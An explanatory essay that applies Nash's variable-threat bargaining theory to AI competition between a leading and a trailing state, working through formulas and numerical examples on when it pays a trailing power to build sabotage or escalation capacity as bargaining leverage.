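# Nash's variable-threat bargaining model and the case for trailing AI powers to invest in spoiler capacity

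## What are states bargaining over, and what is spoiler capacity?

The American mathematician John Nash published his variable-threat bargaining model, part of game theory, in 1953. In the model, two parties each choose what they will do to the other if talks fail, and then divide whatever an agreement would bring. The model is relevant to international competition in artificial intelligence because a state that has fallen behind may still be able to damage the leading state's programme. Spoiler capacity is the means to destroy or delay what another state would gain from AI, without gaining it oneself. Whether this capacity is worth the investment depends on what the two states stand to win, what each would have without an agreement, and how bargaining converts these amounts into shares.

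The leading power (L in formulas) is the state ahead in advanced AI. A trailing power (T) is a state behind it.

### What a lead might decide

The largest claims concern artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. People who want the United States to race for ASI assume that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024) do not endorse this assumption, but they argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that for it to hold, ASI would have to bring a sudden leap in military capability, since rivals could keep pace with a gradual one. ASI would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, so that a nuclear power could no longer credibly threaten to retaliate. If AI instead spreads through economies as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the state with the best models need not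 become dominant.

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI will undo nuclear deterrence. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he argues that AI will not provide a reliable disarming strike or a perfect defence against a well-prepared nuclear opponent. Nobody can rehearse either under real conditions, and the opponent can respond with decoys, randomisation and systems that have no network connection. If so, even a state with an enormous economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Whether Fearon is right affects how badly T would fare without a deal. If he is, a nuclear-armed T keeps its territory and the two states are contesting wealth and influence, but if the advocates of racing are right, T could also lose its independence.

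The longer-term stakes are more speculative. A dominant state could write the rules of international institutions, and AI systems that administered those rules might keep them in force for far longer than any past empire lasted, since exact copies could replace these systems, unlike human officials. The same state might also be the first to build industry in space. The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so even a few per cent of the solar system's resources, let alone those of other stars, would far exceed everything that states now own. Nobody knows whether an AI lead in the 2020s could determine these outcomes. If there is a fair chance that it could, even a small change in T's share would be extremely valuable.

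### Who leads in late 2026

The United States leads in AI, and China is the nearest trailing power. In July 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published tests of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's overall capabilities resemble those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, about six months earlier. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into a single index, puts the average lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14.

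News since then has been mixed. In mid-July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in tests of front-end coding. The headline of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) made a broader claim. By late November, Z.ai's next flagship model was behind schedule, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). They also said Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it lost access to computing power overseas. A US rule that took effect on 19 November targets that access.

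These comparisons leave out whatever the laboratories keep in-house. A six-month gap matters little if AI improves gradually, but it could matter a great deal if the sudden leap Katzke and Futerman describe happens within those six months. A state's place in the AI race also doesn't determine how much harm it can do. Russia is much further behind than China but has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals in the world.

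### The bargaining problem

Two states, L and T, with something to divide face a bargaining problem. Narahari (2012), in *The Two Person Bargaining Problem*, defines it by a feasible set and a disagreement point. The feasible set contains every pair of payoffs the two could reach by some agreement. The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs they get if they reach none. Because the parties can always agree to draw lots between two outcomes, theorists take the feasible set to be convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The Pareto frontier is the part of the set's edge where neither side can do better unless the other does worse.

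A bargain also requires at least one feasible outcome that both sides prefer to disagreement. AI powers probably have one. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race for ASI risks great-power war and loss of control of the AI itself. Both states would give up something to avoid those losses, so an agreement that averts them leaves more to divide than disagreement would.

Many points on the frontier would satisfy both parties, and they disagree about which to choose. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, did not try to model the offers and counter-offers. He wrote down conditions that a settlement between rational parties should meet, and proved that only one rule meets them. In the usual count there are four:

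- Pareto efficiency: the parties do not settle on an outcome if another is available that both prefer.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both gain equally.
- Scale invariance: the agreement does not depend on the units, or the zero point, in which either side measures its payoff.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the parties lose some options that they would not have chosen anyway, the agreement stays as it was.

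(Counts differ. Nash numbered three conditions and built scale invariance into his definition of utility, while Narahari lists a fifth, that neither side accepts less than it would get by walking away.)

The rule that follows is the Nash bargaining solution. Write u_L and u_T for the payoffs under an agreement, and d_L and d_T for the payoffs at the disagreement point. The parties choose the feasible agreement that makes the product of their gains as large as possible:

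(u_L − d_L) × (u_T − d_T)

The proof starts by setting both disagreement payoffs to zero and choosing each side's units so that the feasible point with the largest product is (1, 1), which scale invariance permits. No feasible pair of payoffs can now add up to more than 2. If one did, convexity would make the whole line between it and (1, 1) feasible, and a point on that line close to (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a square that is symmetric between the two parties and has one side along the line u_L + u_T = 2. If every point in the square were available, efficiency and symmetry would make (1, 1) the only possible agreement. The real feasible set leaves out only options that the parties would not have chosen, so the agreement is still (1, 1).

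Suppose that L and T can divide 100 units between them and can transfer payoff to each other one for one, as with money (an assumption known as transferable utility). Without an agreement, L would end up with 60 units and T with 10, and the conflict would destroy the remaining 30. If they agree on 70 for L and 30 for T, they gain 10 and 20, for a product of 200. A split of 80 and 20 also yields 200. A split of 75 and 25 yields 15 × 15 = 225, the highest product possible. At this split, each side gets its disagreement payoff plus half of the 30 units that the agreement saves. Nash likewise found that bargainers who can settle in money make equal profits.

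L takes three times as much as T, although the two gain equally from the deal. Symmetry in Nash's sense means equal bargaining skill and doesn't imply equal power. L's power affects the outcome through the 60 units it could have had without a deal. Narahari notes that, in general, the outcome depends only on the feasible set and the disagreement payoffs, so an army or a lead in AI affects the settlement only to the extent that it changes one of those.

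The model only partly fits real states. Nash assumed that each party fully knows the other's preferences. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders act on what they believe AI can do, which may differ from what it can do. L and T might then disagree about the disagreement point, and one could be insulted by a bargain the other considers generous.

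Nash's 1950 paper also covers only cases in which neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, so a party that refuses a deal is left alone. Two states with hackers and missiles can harm each other without consent. Nash's 1953 paper addresses such cases by letting the parties choose their threats.

### Spoiler capacity

A trailing power can hold three kinds of spoiler capacity. The most obvious is physical sabotage. Katzke and Futerman name data centres and semiconductor plants as likely targets for a state that wants to stop a rival's project before it is finished. Agents might also target power supplies or key staff.

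Cyber operations can reach some of the same targets from a distance. An intruder might corrupt a training run, erase a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) or shut down a data centre's cooling. A trailing power's own AI can help with such attacks. The British and American government testing bodies (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result is weak evidence about attacks on a guarded AI laboratory, but it suggests that the leader also has better tools for sabotage.

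Escalation means intensifying the conflict, with actions ranging from conventional strikes to nuclear threats. Katzke and Futerman think a state facing a permanent loss of security might judge that it could keep a limited attack from escalating further, and they note that Russian military planners have recently raised the idea of limited nuclear strikes. The damage could extend beyond the AI programme, which makes the threat larger but also harder to believe, because the state making it would expect retaliation.

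Spoiler capacity differs from the ability to catch up. Distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a more capable one, is a way to catch up. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* reports that Anthropic attributes at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models to four Chinese AI firms. If the allegation is right, those firms gained capability, and Anthropic still had its models afterwards. Sabotage takes something from L without adding to T's AI. The same break-in can serve either purpose, depending on whether the intruder copies the model weights or wrecks them.

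Spoiler capacity also differs from the ability to win a war, which would let a state take what it wants. Katzke and Futerman observe that the United States might win an all-out war with China but would not risk losing one major city to do so. China's arsenal deters the United States from such a war without giving China any prospect of victory.

Most writing on spoiler capacity treats it as a deterrent. The best-known version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal for states to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. Under MAIM, a state demands that its rival stop. If the threat works, nobody builds the dangerous system and there are no gains from it to divide.

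T could instead use the same capacity to demand a share of the proceeds from L's project while letting it continue. For this to work, the project must survive, because T's share comes out of it, and L must know roughly what T can do. Mueller points out that cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations may stay covert, which protects an attacker from retaliation. Secrecy is less useful to a state that wants a share in return for holding back, since L will not concede anything to avoid a threat it doesn't know about.

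The two uses can overlap. Mueller lists positive inducements, such as agreements to share technology, among the ways to avert an attack on an AI project. His aim is to protect the project, but such an agreement would also give the trailing power a share of the technology.

In the 100-unit example, suppose T can now do enough damage to leave L with 40 units instead of 60 if talks fail. T would still get 10, ignoring for now any losses the attack would cause T itself. An agreement now saves 50 units, which the two sides split equally, so L receives 65 and T receives 35. T's share has risen by 10 units, even though its new capacity produces nothing, doesn't improve its chance of winning the race, and would leave it with the same 10 units if it carried out the attack.

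## How does Nash's 1953 model turn threats into shares?

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, let the parties' threats determine the disagreement point, from which they then bargain as in his 1950 theory.

Suppose L and T could share 100 units if they made a deal. Without a deal, and with no attack by either side, L gets 90 and T gets 2. The other 8 units are losses from an unrestrained race, such as duplicated research, military spending and a higher risk of accidents. L is much further ahead here than in the earlier example, where it could count on 60 units and T on 10. Nobody has measured these quantities, and the numbers are only meant to illustrate a race whose winner takes nearly everything.

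### The stages of the game

Sechiyama, in *On the Nash Solution*, divides the 1953 game into four stages:

1. Each party chooses a threat, meaning the action it will take if talks fail. It may choose a lottery over several actions, such as a 30% chance of an attack.
2. Each party learns the other's threat.
3. Each party demands a payoff for itself, without knowing what the other is demanding.
4. If the feasible set contains the pair of demands, both parties get what they demanded. If it doesn't, both carry out their threats and receive the disagreement payoffs.

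The parties make decisions only in stages 1 and 3. They know each other's options and payoffs throughout, and they cannot go back on a threat, although real states often can.

Nash knew that a single exchange of demands is a crude picture of diplomacy. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) quotes his remark that no game can include every possible bargaining device. He thought a simplified negotiation would be adequate if each participant could still use all the essential strengths of its position.

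Game theorists solve a game like this backward. They first work out which demands the parties would make after any pair of threats, and then which threats the parties would choose, knowing the demands that would follow.

### Why the demands settle at one point

Suppose L and T have both threatened only to go their own way, so the disagreement point is 90 for L and 2 for T. If L demands 97, T does best to demand exactly 3, because asking for more would make the demands incompatible and leave T with 2. Likewise, if T demands 3, L cannot improve on 97. The demands are therefore in equilibrium, meaning neither party can gain by changing only its own demand.

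But 91 for L and 9 for T is also an equilibrium, as is every other division of the 100 units that gives L at least 90 and T at least 2. In some equilibria, the two sides reach no deal. Suppose L demands 99 and T demands 11. T could get a deal only by lowering its demand to 1, and L only by lowering its demand to 89, but each would rather take its disagreement payoff.

Nash chose among these equilibria by smoothing the game. In the original version, a pair of demands on the frontier always succeeds, and a pair slightly beyond it always fails. In the smoothed version, a function h equals 1 for every feasible pair of demands and falls continuously towards 0 as the demands move further outside the feasible set. One can read h as the probability that the demands are compatible when the parties are slightly unsure how much there is to divide.

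A bargainer who asks for more now risks losing the agreement, and that risk matters most to the party with the most to lose. Suppose L asks for about 97 and T for about 3, and raising either demand by 0.1 units would add five percentage points to the chance of failure. L stands to gain 7 units over its disagreement payoff, and T stands to gain 1. T would gain 0.1 units by asking for more, against an expected loss of about 0.05, so it raises its demand. L would give up 0.1 units by asking for less but avoid an expected loss of 0.35, so it lowers its demand. This adjustment stops only when both have equal gains at stake, with 94 for L and 6 for T.

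The argument doesn't depend on these figures. Let x_L and x_T be the two demands, measured as gains over the disagreement payoffs. L chooses x_L to maximise x_L × h, and T chooses x_T to maximise x_T × h. Since L takes x_T as fixed and positive, the x_L that maximises x_L × h also maximises x_L × x_T × h. The same reasoning applies to T. A pair of demands that maximises x_L × x_T × h is therefore an equilibrium, because each demand is a best reply to the other.

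Let p be the largest product of gains in the feasible set. Since h equals 1 throughout that set, the maximum of x_L × x_T × h is at least p. Since h is never above 1, the product x_L × x_T at that maximum is also at least p. As the uncertainty shrinks, h drops more steeply outside the feasible set, which forces the equilibrium demands closer to the set. The demands therefore converge on the only feasible point with a product of gains as large as p, which is the Nash bargaining solution.

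Vanishing uncertainty is a rather artificial reason to prefer one equilibrium, and later theorists have looked for better reasons. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, formalised a suggestion about the choice of equilibrium that Nash had made but never pursued. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, built a one-shot model whose only equilibrium is an equal split. Each bargainer in the model chooses how tough to be, and more toughness always raises the risk of breakdown.

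*Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games With Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) models two parties who act and make demands each round until one accepts the other's terms in an enforceable contract. Without further assumptions, almost any division of the gains is possible. Abreu and Pearce then add a small probability that either party is obstinate, meaning it follows a fixed pattern of demands and actions and never concedes. A rational party can pretend to be obstinate and wait for the other to give in. As the probability of real obstinacy approaches zero, the division approaches the one in Nash's 1953 game, provided that the possible obstinate types include one that demands Nash's share and carries out Nash's threat while it waits. A party does well if its actions hurt the other side without hurting itself too much, because the other side then loses more by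 waiting.

### Choosing the threats

At stage 1, L and T both know they will end up at the Nash bargaining solution for whatever disagreement point their threats create, so each chooses its threat to move that solution in its own favour.

L and T both want a deal, but they have no common interest in the threat stage. Every settlement lies on the Pareto frontier, so a threat that raises T's payoff must lower L's. Abreu and Pearce conclude that the threat game has an equilibrium, and that if it has several, they all yield the same payoffs. Each party can even take its threat from a different equilibrium without changing those payoffs. The threat stage therefore doesn't need an extra argument to pick out one outcome, as the demand stage did.

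The proof that an equilibrium exists, as Sechiyama sets it out, uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. For each threat L might make, T has a convex set of best replies. If a sequence of L's threats converges and T's best replies to them also converge, the limit of those replies is a best reply to the limit of the threats. L's best replies to T have the same properties. The theorem then guarantees at least one pair of threats in which each is a best reply to the other. These are the optimal threats, and if the model holds, neither party ever carries them out.

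### The axiomatic route

Nash also derived his solution from axioms, an approach he had announced in a 1950 RAND paper with the same title. He thought the two approaches were complementary, and Binmore and colleagues quote him as writing that "each helps to justify and clarify the other".

The conditions from 1950 (efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and independence of irrelevant alternatives) still apply. They are enough when each party has only one possible threat, because the disagreement point is then fixed. Nash added two axioms to cover the choice among several threats. The first is that a party's payoff cannot rise when it loses one of its possible threats. The second is that both parties can be restricted to a single threat each without raising T's payoff, and to a single, possibly different, threat each without raising L's.

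The proof starts with v_T and v_L, the payoffs the parties get with their optimal threats. Suppose T loses every threat except its optimal one. By the axiom about lost options, this cannot raise T's payoff. L can then be restricted to a single threat in a way that also doesn't raise T's payoff. The disagreement point is now fixed, so T gets its payoff from the ordinary Nash bargaining solution. That payoff is at least v_T, because T's optimal threat guarantees v_T against any threat L might make. Since neither restriction raised T's payoff, T must have had at least v_T in the original game. By the same reasoning, L must have had at least v_L. The pair (v_T, v_L) lies on the Pareto frontier, so neither party can have had more.

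The axiom says that losing options never helps a player, but a general who burns the bridge behind his army may gain by giving up the chance to retreat, if the enemy now believes that he will fight. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, accept that extra options can hurt a player in ordinary noncooperative games. They defend the axiom by imagining an arbiter, who would naturally reward the parties for revealing their options, or at least would not punish them. A more direct defence is that the general gains only because burning the bridge commits him to fight, and players in Nash's 1953 game can commit themselves at stage 1 without first removing any options.

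If the axiom is right, new spoiler capacity cannot reduce what T gets from a given bargain, since T can ignore it. This leaves aside the cost of building the capacity and any change in what L can do.

### Half the sum and half the difference

Transferable utility makes the model much simpler. Let s be the largest total that L and T can reach by agreement. Without an agreement they would have d_T + d_L between them, so a deal saves them s − d_T − d_L. They split this equally, and T gets

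u_T = d_T + (s − d_T − d_L)/2 = (s + d_T − d_L)/2

while L gets u_L = (s + d_L − d_T)/2.

The settlement depends on the disagreement payoffs only through their difference, d_T − d_L. If a breakdown in talks became 5 units worse for both sides, the settlement would not change. Threats cannot change s either, because s depends on what the parties could achieve together. T therefore chooses its threat to make d_T − d_L as large as possible, while L tries to make it as small as possible.

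L and T are therefore playing a zero-sum game over the difference. By von Neumann's minmax theorem, this game has a value, δ, which is T's threat power. T has a threat that secures a difference of at least δ whatever L threatens, and L has a threat that keeps the difference from exceeding δ whatever T threatens. In the settlement, T gets half the sum plus half its threat power, (s + δ)/2, and L gets (s − δ)/2. Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, credit this simple formulation to the game theorist Lloyd Shapley.

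In the example of L and T, s is 100. Neither party has any means of attack yet, so δ is 2 − 90, or −88. T gets (100 − 88)/2 = 6 and L gets 94, the same division as in the demand game. T's share would rise by half a unit for each unit taken off L's disagreement payoff or added to T's own. T would get an equal share only if L expected to do no better than T without a deal.

This arithmetic assumes that L can pass payoff to T without loss. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, describe a case where this holds exactly. If both parties want a single prize, and each measures its payoff by its probability of getting the prize, one party can give up a percentage point of probability and the other gains the full point.

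### A game that only looks symmetric

Threat power can be hard to see in a list of payoffs. In the first example in Kohlberg and Neyman's 2017 paper, two players have two actions each. Player 1 chooses the row, player 2 chooses the column, and each cell gives player 1's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | −1, −2 |
| Bottom | −2, −1 | 1, 2 |

Two cells give the highest total payoff, 3. In one, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1, and in the other these payoffs are reversed. Each player can also guarantee itself an expected payoff of 0, but no more, by randomising. Player 1 does this by choosing between its two moves with equal probability, and player 2 by choosing Left with probability two-thirds. An equal split of 1.5 each therefore seems the obvious settlement.

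Player 1's payoff minus player 2's is 1 in both cells of the top row and −1 in both cells of the bottom row. Player 1 therefore decides who comes out ahead, while player 2 can decide only whether both players do well or badly. By threatening to play Top, player 1 secures a difference of δ = 1, and the settlement gives player 1 (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and player 2 (3 − 1)/2 = 1.

Player 2 might respond with its harshest threat, which is to play Right. That would leave player 1 with −1 and player 2 with −2 if talks failed. A deal would then yield 6 units more than disagreement, so each player would gain 3 and they would again end up with 2 and 1. Player 2 can therefore make disagreement far worse for both players without increasing its own share of the deal.

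The optimal threats may also be very different from what the parties would do if they simply failed to agree. Sechiyama gives the example of two mineral spring owners who sell the same water at a price of 10 minus twice their combined output. If each owner chose its output to maximize its own profit, each would sell 5/3 units and earn about 5.6. If they acted together, they would sell 5/2 units and earn 12.5 in total. In the threat game, each owner threatens to sell 5/2 units by itself. If both carried out their threats, the price would fall to zero and neither would earn anything.

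The threats cancel out, and the owners settle on 6.25 each. They would have settled on the same figure if both had threatened only ordinary competition. But if just one had done so, the other could have gained by threatening to flood the market, so each owner has a reason to make a harsh threat.

### The cooperative and competitive parts

Kalai and Kalai reach the same formula by splitting any game with transferable utility into two simpler ones. In each cell of the payoff table, let a and b be the payoffs of players 1 and 2. Then

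(a, b) = ((a + b)/2, (a + b)/2) + ((a − b)/2, (b − a)/2)

The team game, on the left of the plus sign, gives both players the same payoff, so they both want the cell with the highest total. The game on the right is zero-sum. Each player's value in the whole game is its payoff from the best cell of the team game plus its minmax value in the zero-sum game. Kalai and Kalai call this value the coco value, short for cooperative-competitive.

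Their example concerns two hot-dog vendors in a beach town, who can each set up at the beach (200 customers) or at the airport (80 customers). Player 1 makes $3 from each customer and player 2 makes $1, and if they choose the same place they divide the customers equally. If they choose independently, both go to the beach, where player 1 earns $300 and player 2 earns $100. If player 2 went to the airport instead, player 1 would earn $600 and player 2 would earn $80. Their total would rise from $400 to $680, but player 2 would be $20 worse off, so it needs a side payment.

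In the team game, the vendors split $680 equally, so each gets $340. In the zero-sum game, both threaten to go to the beach, where player 1 would earn $300 and player 2 would earn $100. Half of that difference, $100, moves from player 2 to player 1. The coco value is therefore $440 for player 1 and $240 for player 2. Player 1 takes the beach and pays player 2 $160 to stay away.

For L and T, the cooperative part gives each 50 units. The competitive part moves 44 units from T to L, which again leaves T with 6 and L with 94. T's weakness comes entirely from the competitive part, which is the only part spoiler capacity can change.

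Kalai and Kalai also found that several theorists' solutions agree when side payments are possible, even though Nash modelled bargaining, Howard Raiffa imagined an arbiter seeking an equitable outcome, and Reinhard Selten worked from his own axioms. So the half-sum, half-difference formula doesn't depend on Nash's rule of maximising the product of gains. It still requires binding agreements, side payments and risk-neutral players, which Kalai and Kalai mention as limits on where the theory applies.

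### When payoff does not transfer one for one

States cannot always transfer value to each other without loss. Technology that L hands over may be worth less to T than to L, and T may value the first few units more than later ones. Then the total s has no clear meaning, and the parties need an exchange rate between their payoffs.

The slope of the Pareto frontier gives the rate at which one party's payoff trades for the other's. Close to the settlement, the frontier is nearly a straight line, λ_T u_T + λ_L u_L = constant, and the ratio of the weights λ_T and λ_L is that rate. If L must give up two units for T to gain one, λ_T is twice λ_L.

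At the settlement the product of gains is as large as possible, so a tiny move along the frontier leaves it unchanged. Suppose that the move gives T an extra ε/λ_T and costs L ε/λ_L. The product rises by (u_L − d_L) × ε/λ_T and falls by (u_T − d_T) × ε/λ_L. Setting these equal yields

λ_T(u_T − d_T) = λ_L(u_L − d_L)

The parties still gain equally, but only after the weights put their gains on a common scale. Sechiyama states the same condition in terms of slopes. The line from the disagreement point to the settlement is as steep as the frontier but slopes the opposite way.

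The condition also determines the threats. Rearranged, it becomes

λ_T u_T − λ_L u_L = λ_T d_T − λ_L d_L

All disagreement points with the same value on the right-hand side lead to the same settlement, and a higher value moves the settlement in T's favour. T's optimal threat therefore maximises λ_T d_T − λ_L d_L, and L's optimal threat minimises it. When both weights are 1, this is the zero-sum game over d_T − d_L.

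Suppose that half of anything L hands over is wasted, perhaps because T cannot make full use of foreign technology. The frontier is then u_L + 2u_T = 100, with λ_L = 1 and λ_T = 2. Without a deal, the weighted total is 90 + 2 × 2 = 94, so a deal adds 6 weighted units and each party gets 3 of them. L rises to 93. T's 3 weighted units equal only 1.5 of its own, so it ends up with 3.5 instead of the 6 it would get without the waste. The waste also weakens T's threats. A unit that T loses now counts twice as much as a unit that L loses, so a threat is worth making only if carrying it out would reduce L's payoff by more than twice as much as T's.

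The weights here are the same all along the frontier. On a curved frontier they depend on where the settlement falls, the settlement depends on the threats, and the best threats depend on the weights, so one has to solve for all three together. For example, L might be able to transfer resources freely while T's payoff grows only with the square root of its resources. If the parties would again hold 90 and 2 units without a deal, the product of gains is largest when T gets about 5.6 units, slightly less than before. T would lose a good deal from breakdown compared with what it would gain from a little extra, so it settles for less. Rasmusen likewise found that the more risk-averse bargainer receives the smaller share.

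### Threats that hurt their maker more than their target

A party with a terrible weapon does not always have a useful threat. In Example 9 of Kohlberg and Neyman's 2017 paper, player 1 chooses between two outcomes and player 2 makes no choice. The first outcome gives each player 3 units, and the second gives player 1 nothing and player 2 1 unit. If player 1 carried out a threat to choose the second, it would lose 3 units and player 2 would lose 2.

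The difference between player 1's payoff and player 2's is 0 in the good outcome and −1 in the bad one. Player 1 wants the difference to be as large as possible, so it doesn't use the threat. The value of the zero-sum game is 0, and the players settle on 3 each, as they would if the bad outcome did not exist.

A solution that Shapley proposed before Nash's idea spread gives 4 to player 1 and 2 to player 2. Player 1 can guarantee itself 3 by choosing the good outcome, while player 2 can be sure of only 1, because player 1 might choose the bad one. Each player receives that guaranteed amount plus half of the remaining 2 units. The calculation counts both player 1's payoff from the good outcome and its threat of the bad one, although player 1 cannot choose both. Shapley reported the objection that this method does not distinguish threats that damage only the target from threats that damage both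 sides.

In Kohlberg and Neyman's 2021 paper, a threat gradually loses value as carrying it out does more harm to the player making it. Player 2 chooses between a column where the ordinary payoffs are 1 for player 1 and 5 for player 2, and another where they are 2 and 4. Player 1 can accept these payoffs, which total 6 in either column, or reduce both players to 0. Without any means of destruction, player 1 would settle for 1, since player 2 can hold the difference between player 1's payoff and its own to −4. With the threat, player 1 can raise that difference to 0 and get 3. If carrying out the threat would instead leave player 1 with −1 in the first column, the best difference it can secure is −1, and it gets 2.5, so one more unit of harm to itself reduces its settlement by half a unit.

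If player 1 were free to reconsider, it would never carry out its threat, because accepting the ordinary payoffs always leaves it better off than destroying them. In a purely competitive analysis, the threat has no effect, and player 1 gets 1 while player 2 gets 5. Player 1 gets 2 more units in Nash's model only because players there must do what they threatened.

Suppose a conflict would destroy both of the trailing power T's units and one of L's 90. If T threatened it, the disagreement point would become 89 for L and 0 for T, and T's settlement would be (100 + 0 − 89)/2 = 5.5. T is better off making no such threat and settling for 6 units. T would gain from the threat only if L stood to lose more than 2 units in the conflict.

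## When does it pay a trailing state to build the capacity to do harm?

In Nash's 1953 game, each party's means of attack are fixed from the start. A trailing power T that wants a new means of attack must pay for it, probably years before any talks. We can include this decision by adding an investment stage before Nash's four stages. T decides how much to spend, both states see the result, and the game then continues as before. For now, we assume that the leading power L does nothing in response and would still simply go its own way if talks failed.

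Economists have built models of this kind for cartels, lawsuits and armies. Skaperdas (2006) notes in *Bargaining versus Fighting* that money spent on arms or litigation changes both the disagreement point and the set of possible agreements. None of these models concerns AI. The rules and figures for L and T are new applications of Nash's formula, not published results.

### The investment rule

If T carried out its threat, L would lose D units and T itself would lose c, including any losses from retaliation. The disagreement point therefore moves from 90 for L and 2 for T to 90 − D and 2 − c. By the half-sum, half-difference formula, T's settlement rises from 6 units to

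6 + (D − c)/2

If the capacity costs k units, T gains from building it when

(D − c)/2 > k

The net harm, D − c, has to be more than twice the cost because T collects only half of it.

With a sabotage capability of D = 40 and c = 1, L would have 50 units and T would have 1 if talks failed. An agreement saves the other 49, which they split equally, leaving L with 74.5 and T with 25.5. If the capability costs 5 units, T keeps 20.5, which is 14.5 more than it had before. L is 19.5 units worse off, so together they lose the 5 units T spent on a capability it never uses.

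The cost k doesn't affect the bargain itself, because T has already spent it when talks begin and cannot recover it. In principle, T could do better by threatening to build the capability and attack only if talks failed. The cost k would then be part of the cost of carrying out the threat. T would gain (40 − 1 − 5)/2 = 17 units instead of 14.5, and would spend nothing if talks succeeded. This works only if L believes that T could still build the capability in time to do the same damage. Recruiting insiders or finding a way into a guarded network may take years, so T probably has to build before talks begin.

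T must also decide how much to build. Suppose its first unit of spending adds 15 units of net harm, the second adds 10, the third 7, the fourth 4, the fifth 3 and the sixth 1.5. T's settlement rises by half of the net harm added, so the fifth unit raises it by 1.5, but the sixth would raise it by only 0.75, less than it costs. T should therefore stop after five. In general, T should spend another unit only if it adds more than two units of net harm. This rule assumes that returns fall steadily. Some weapons are useless until they are complete, and for those T has to compare the total cost with half of the total net harm.

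### Idle factories and guns

The closest precedent is Osborne and Pitchik's *Cartels, Profits and Excess Capacity* (1987), from industrial economics. In their model, two firms first choose how much production capacity to build and then negotiate how much each may sell at the monopoly price. The firms divide the monopoly profit by the half-sum, half-difference formula, with the profits they would earn in a price war as their disagreement payoffs. They build more capacity than they will use if a unit of capacity costs less than half the monopoly profit margin, whatever the shape of the demand curve.

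The half arises for the same reason as in T's case. If two equal firms had a combined capacity that exactly matched the monopoly output and their talks failed, both would sell all they could make. One more unit of capacity would earn its owner about one margin, while the slight fall in price would reduce both firms' profits equally. The difference between their fallback profits would therefore grow by about one margin, and the owner's settlement would grow by half of that.

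Idle capacity is also more valuable when customers respond strongly to price cuts, because the firm that cuts its price then loses less and its rival loses more. For T, this corresponds to a lower c and a higher D. But once each firm could supply the entire market at a price equal to cost, further capacity adds no leverage, just as T would gain nothing from more spoiler capacity once it could destroy L's entire programme. Unlike spoiler capacity, an idle factory would earn its owner some money in a price war.

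Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, studied a case closer to war. Two parties dispute a piece of land, and each divides its workforce between making guns and producing goods. Guns improve a party's chance of winning a fight, but making them leaves fewer workers to produce goods. The two then settle without fighting, by a rule they both know in advance.

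The rule for dividing the land affects how heavily the parties arm. Identical parties buy the most guns if they split equally what an agreement adds to their disagreement payoffs, which is also Nash's rule when payoff is transferable. They buy the fewest if each gives up the same amount from the best outcome it could have hoped for. Each gets half the land under either rule, so the extra guns are wasted. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* extends the analysis to parties that can also trade. In that case, Nash bargaining always leads to some arming, but other rules can support peace without arms if the gains from trade are large.

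T therefore gains from its investment only to the extent that L lets threats affect the division. Anbarci and colleagues suggest that diplomats' complaints about threats may help maintain a norm that saves everyone money, even though such complaints can sound hypocritical when they come from armed states.

They also point out that when one party buys guns, less remains for both to share, but only the buyer benefits. This would apply to T if it built its sabotage capability with engineers whose other work would have been valuable only under an agreement. The joint total would then fall by k, but T's fallback would not, so T would lose only k/2. The investment would be worthwhile whenever D − c exceeded k.

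### Attacks that fail and attacks that nobody ordered

An attempted attack may not work. Let q be the chance of success, and suppose that T suffers the self-harm c either way, since L may retaliate against a failed attack too. If L is risk-neutral, it treats the threat as an expected loss of qD, and T's gain becomes

(qD − c)/2 − k

If the sabotage capability has a 50% chance of success (q = 50%), its net gain is 4.5 units, compared with 14.5 if success is certain. Below q = 27.5%, it is not worth building. A more cautious L might concede more than these figures imply to avoid risking its programme.

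The capacity might also be used without a decision by anyone in charge. Malware might activate early, or an officer might misread an order. Let a be the chance that this happens after L and T have made a deal. If both know the risk when they bargain, it lowers the value of an agreement by a(D + c), and T bears half of that. With the sabotage capability, a 5% risk lowers T's payoff by about 1 unit. The loss could be larger, because L might respond to an accidental attack by cancelling the deal.

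A danger of accidents can also help the side that creates it, provided the danger ends when the two sides agree. The economist Thomas Schelling called this kind of brinkmanship "the threat that leaves something to chance". *Political Brinkmanship and Compromise* (Herrera, Macé and Núñez, 2023) models it with two parties who consider a new, randomly drawn proposal in each round. Whenever they fail to agree, there is a small chance of a crisis that leaves both worse off than the status quo. The danger always makes the parties willing to accept a wider range of deals. If disagreement was already more likely than agreement, the danger lowers their combined welfare, but the side that a crisis would hurt less can still gain from it.

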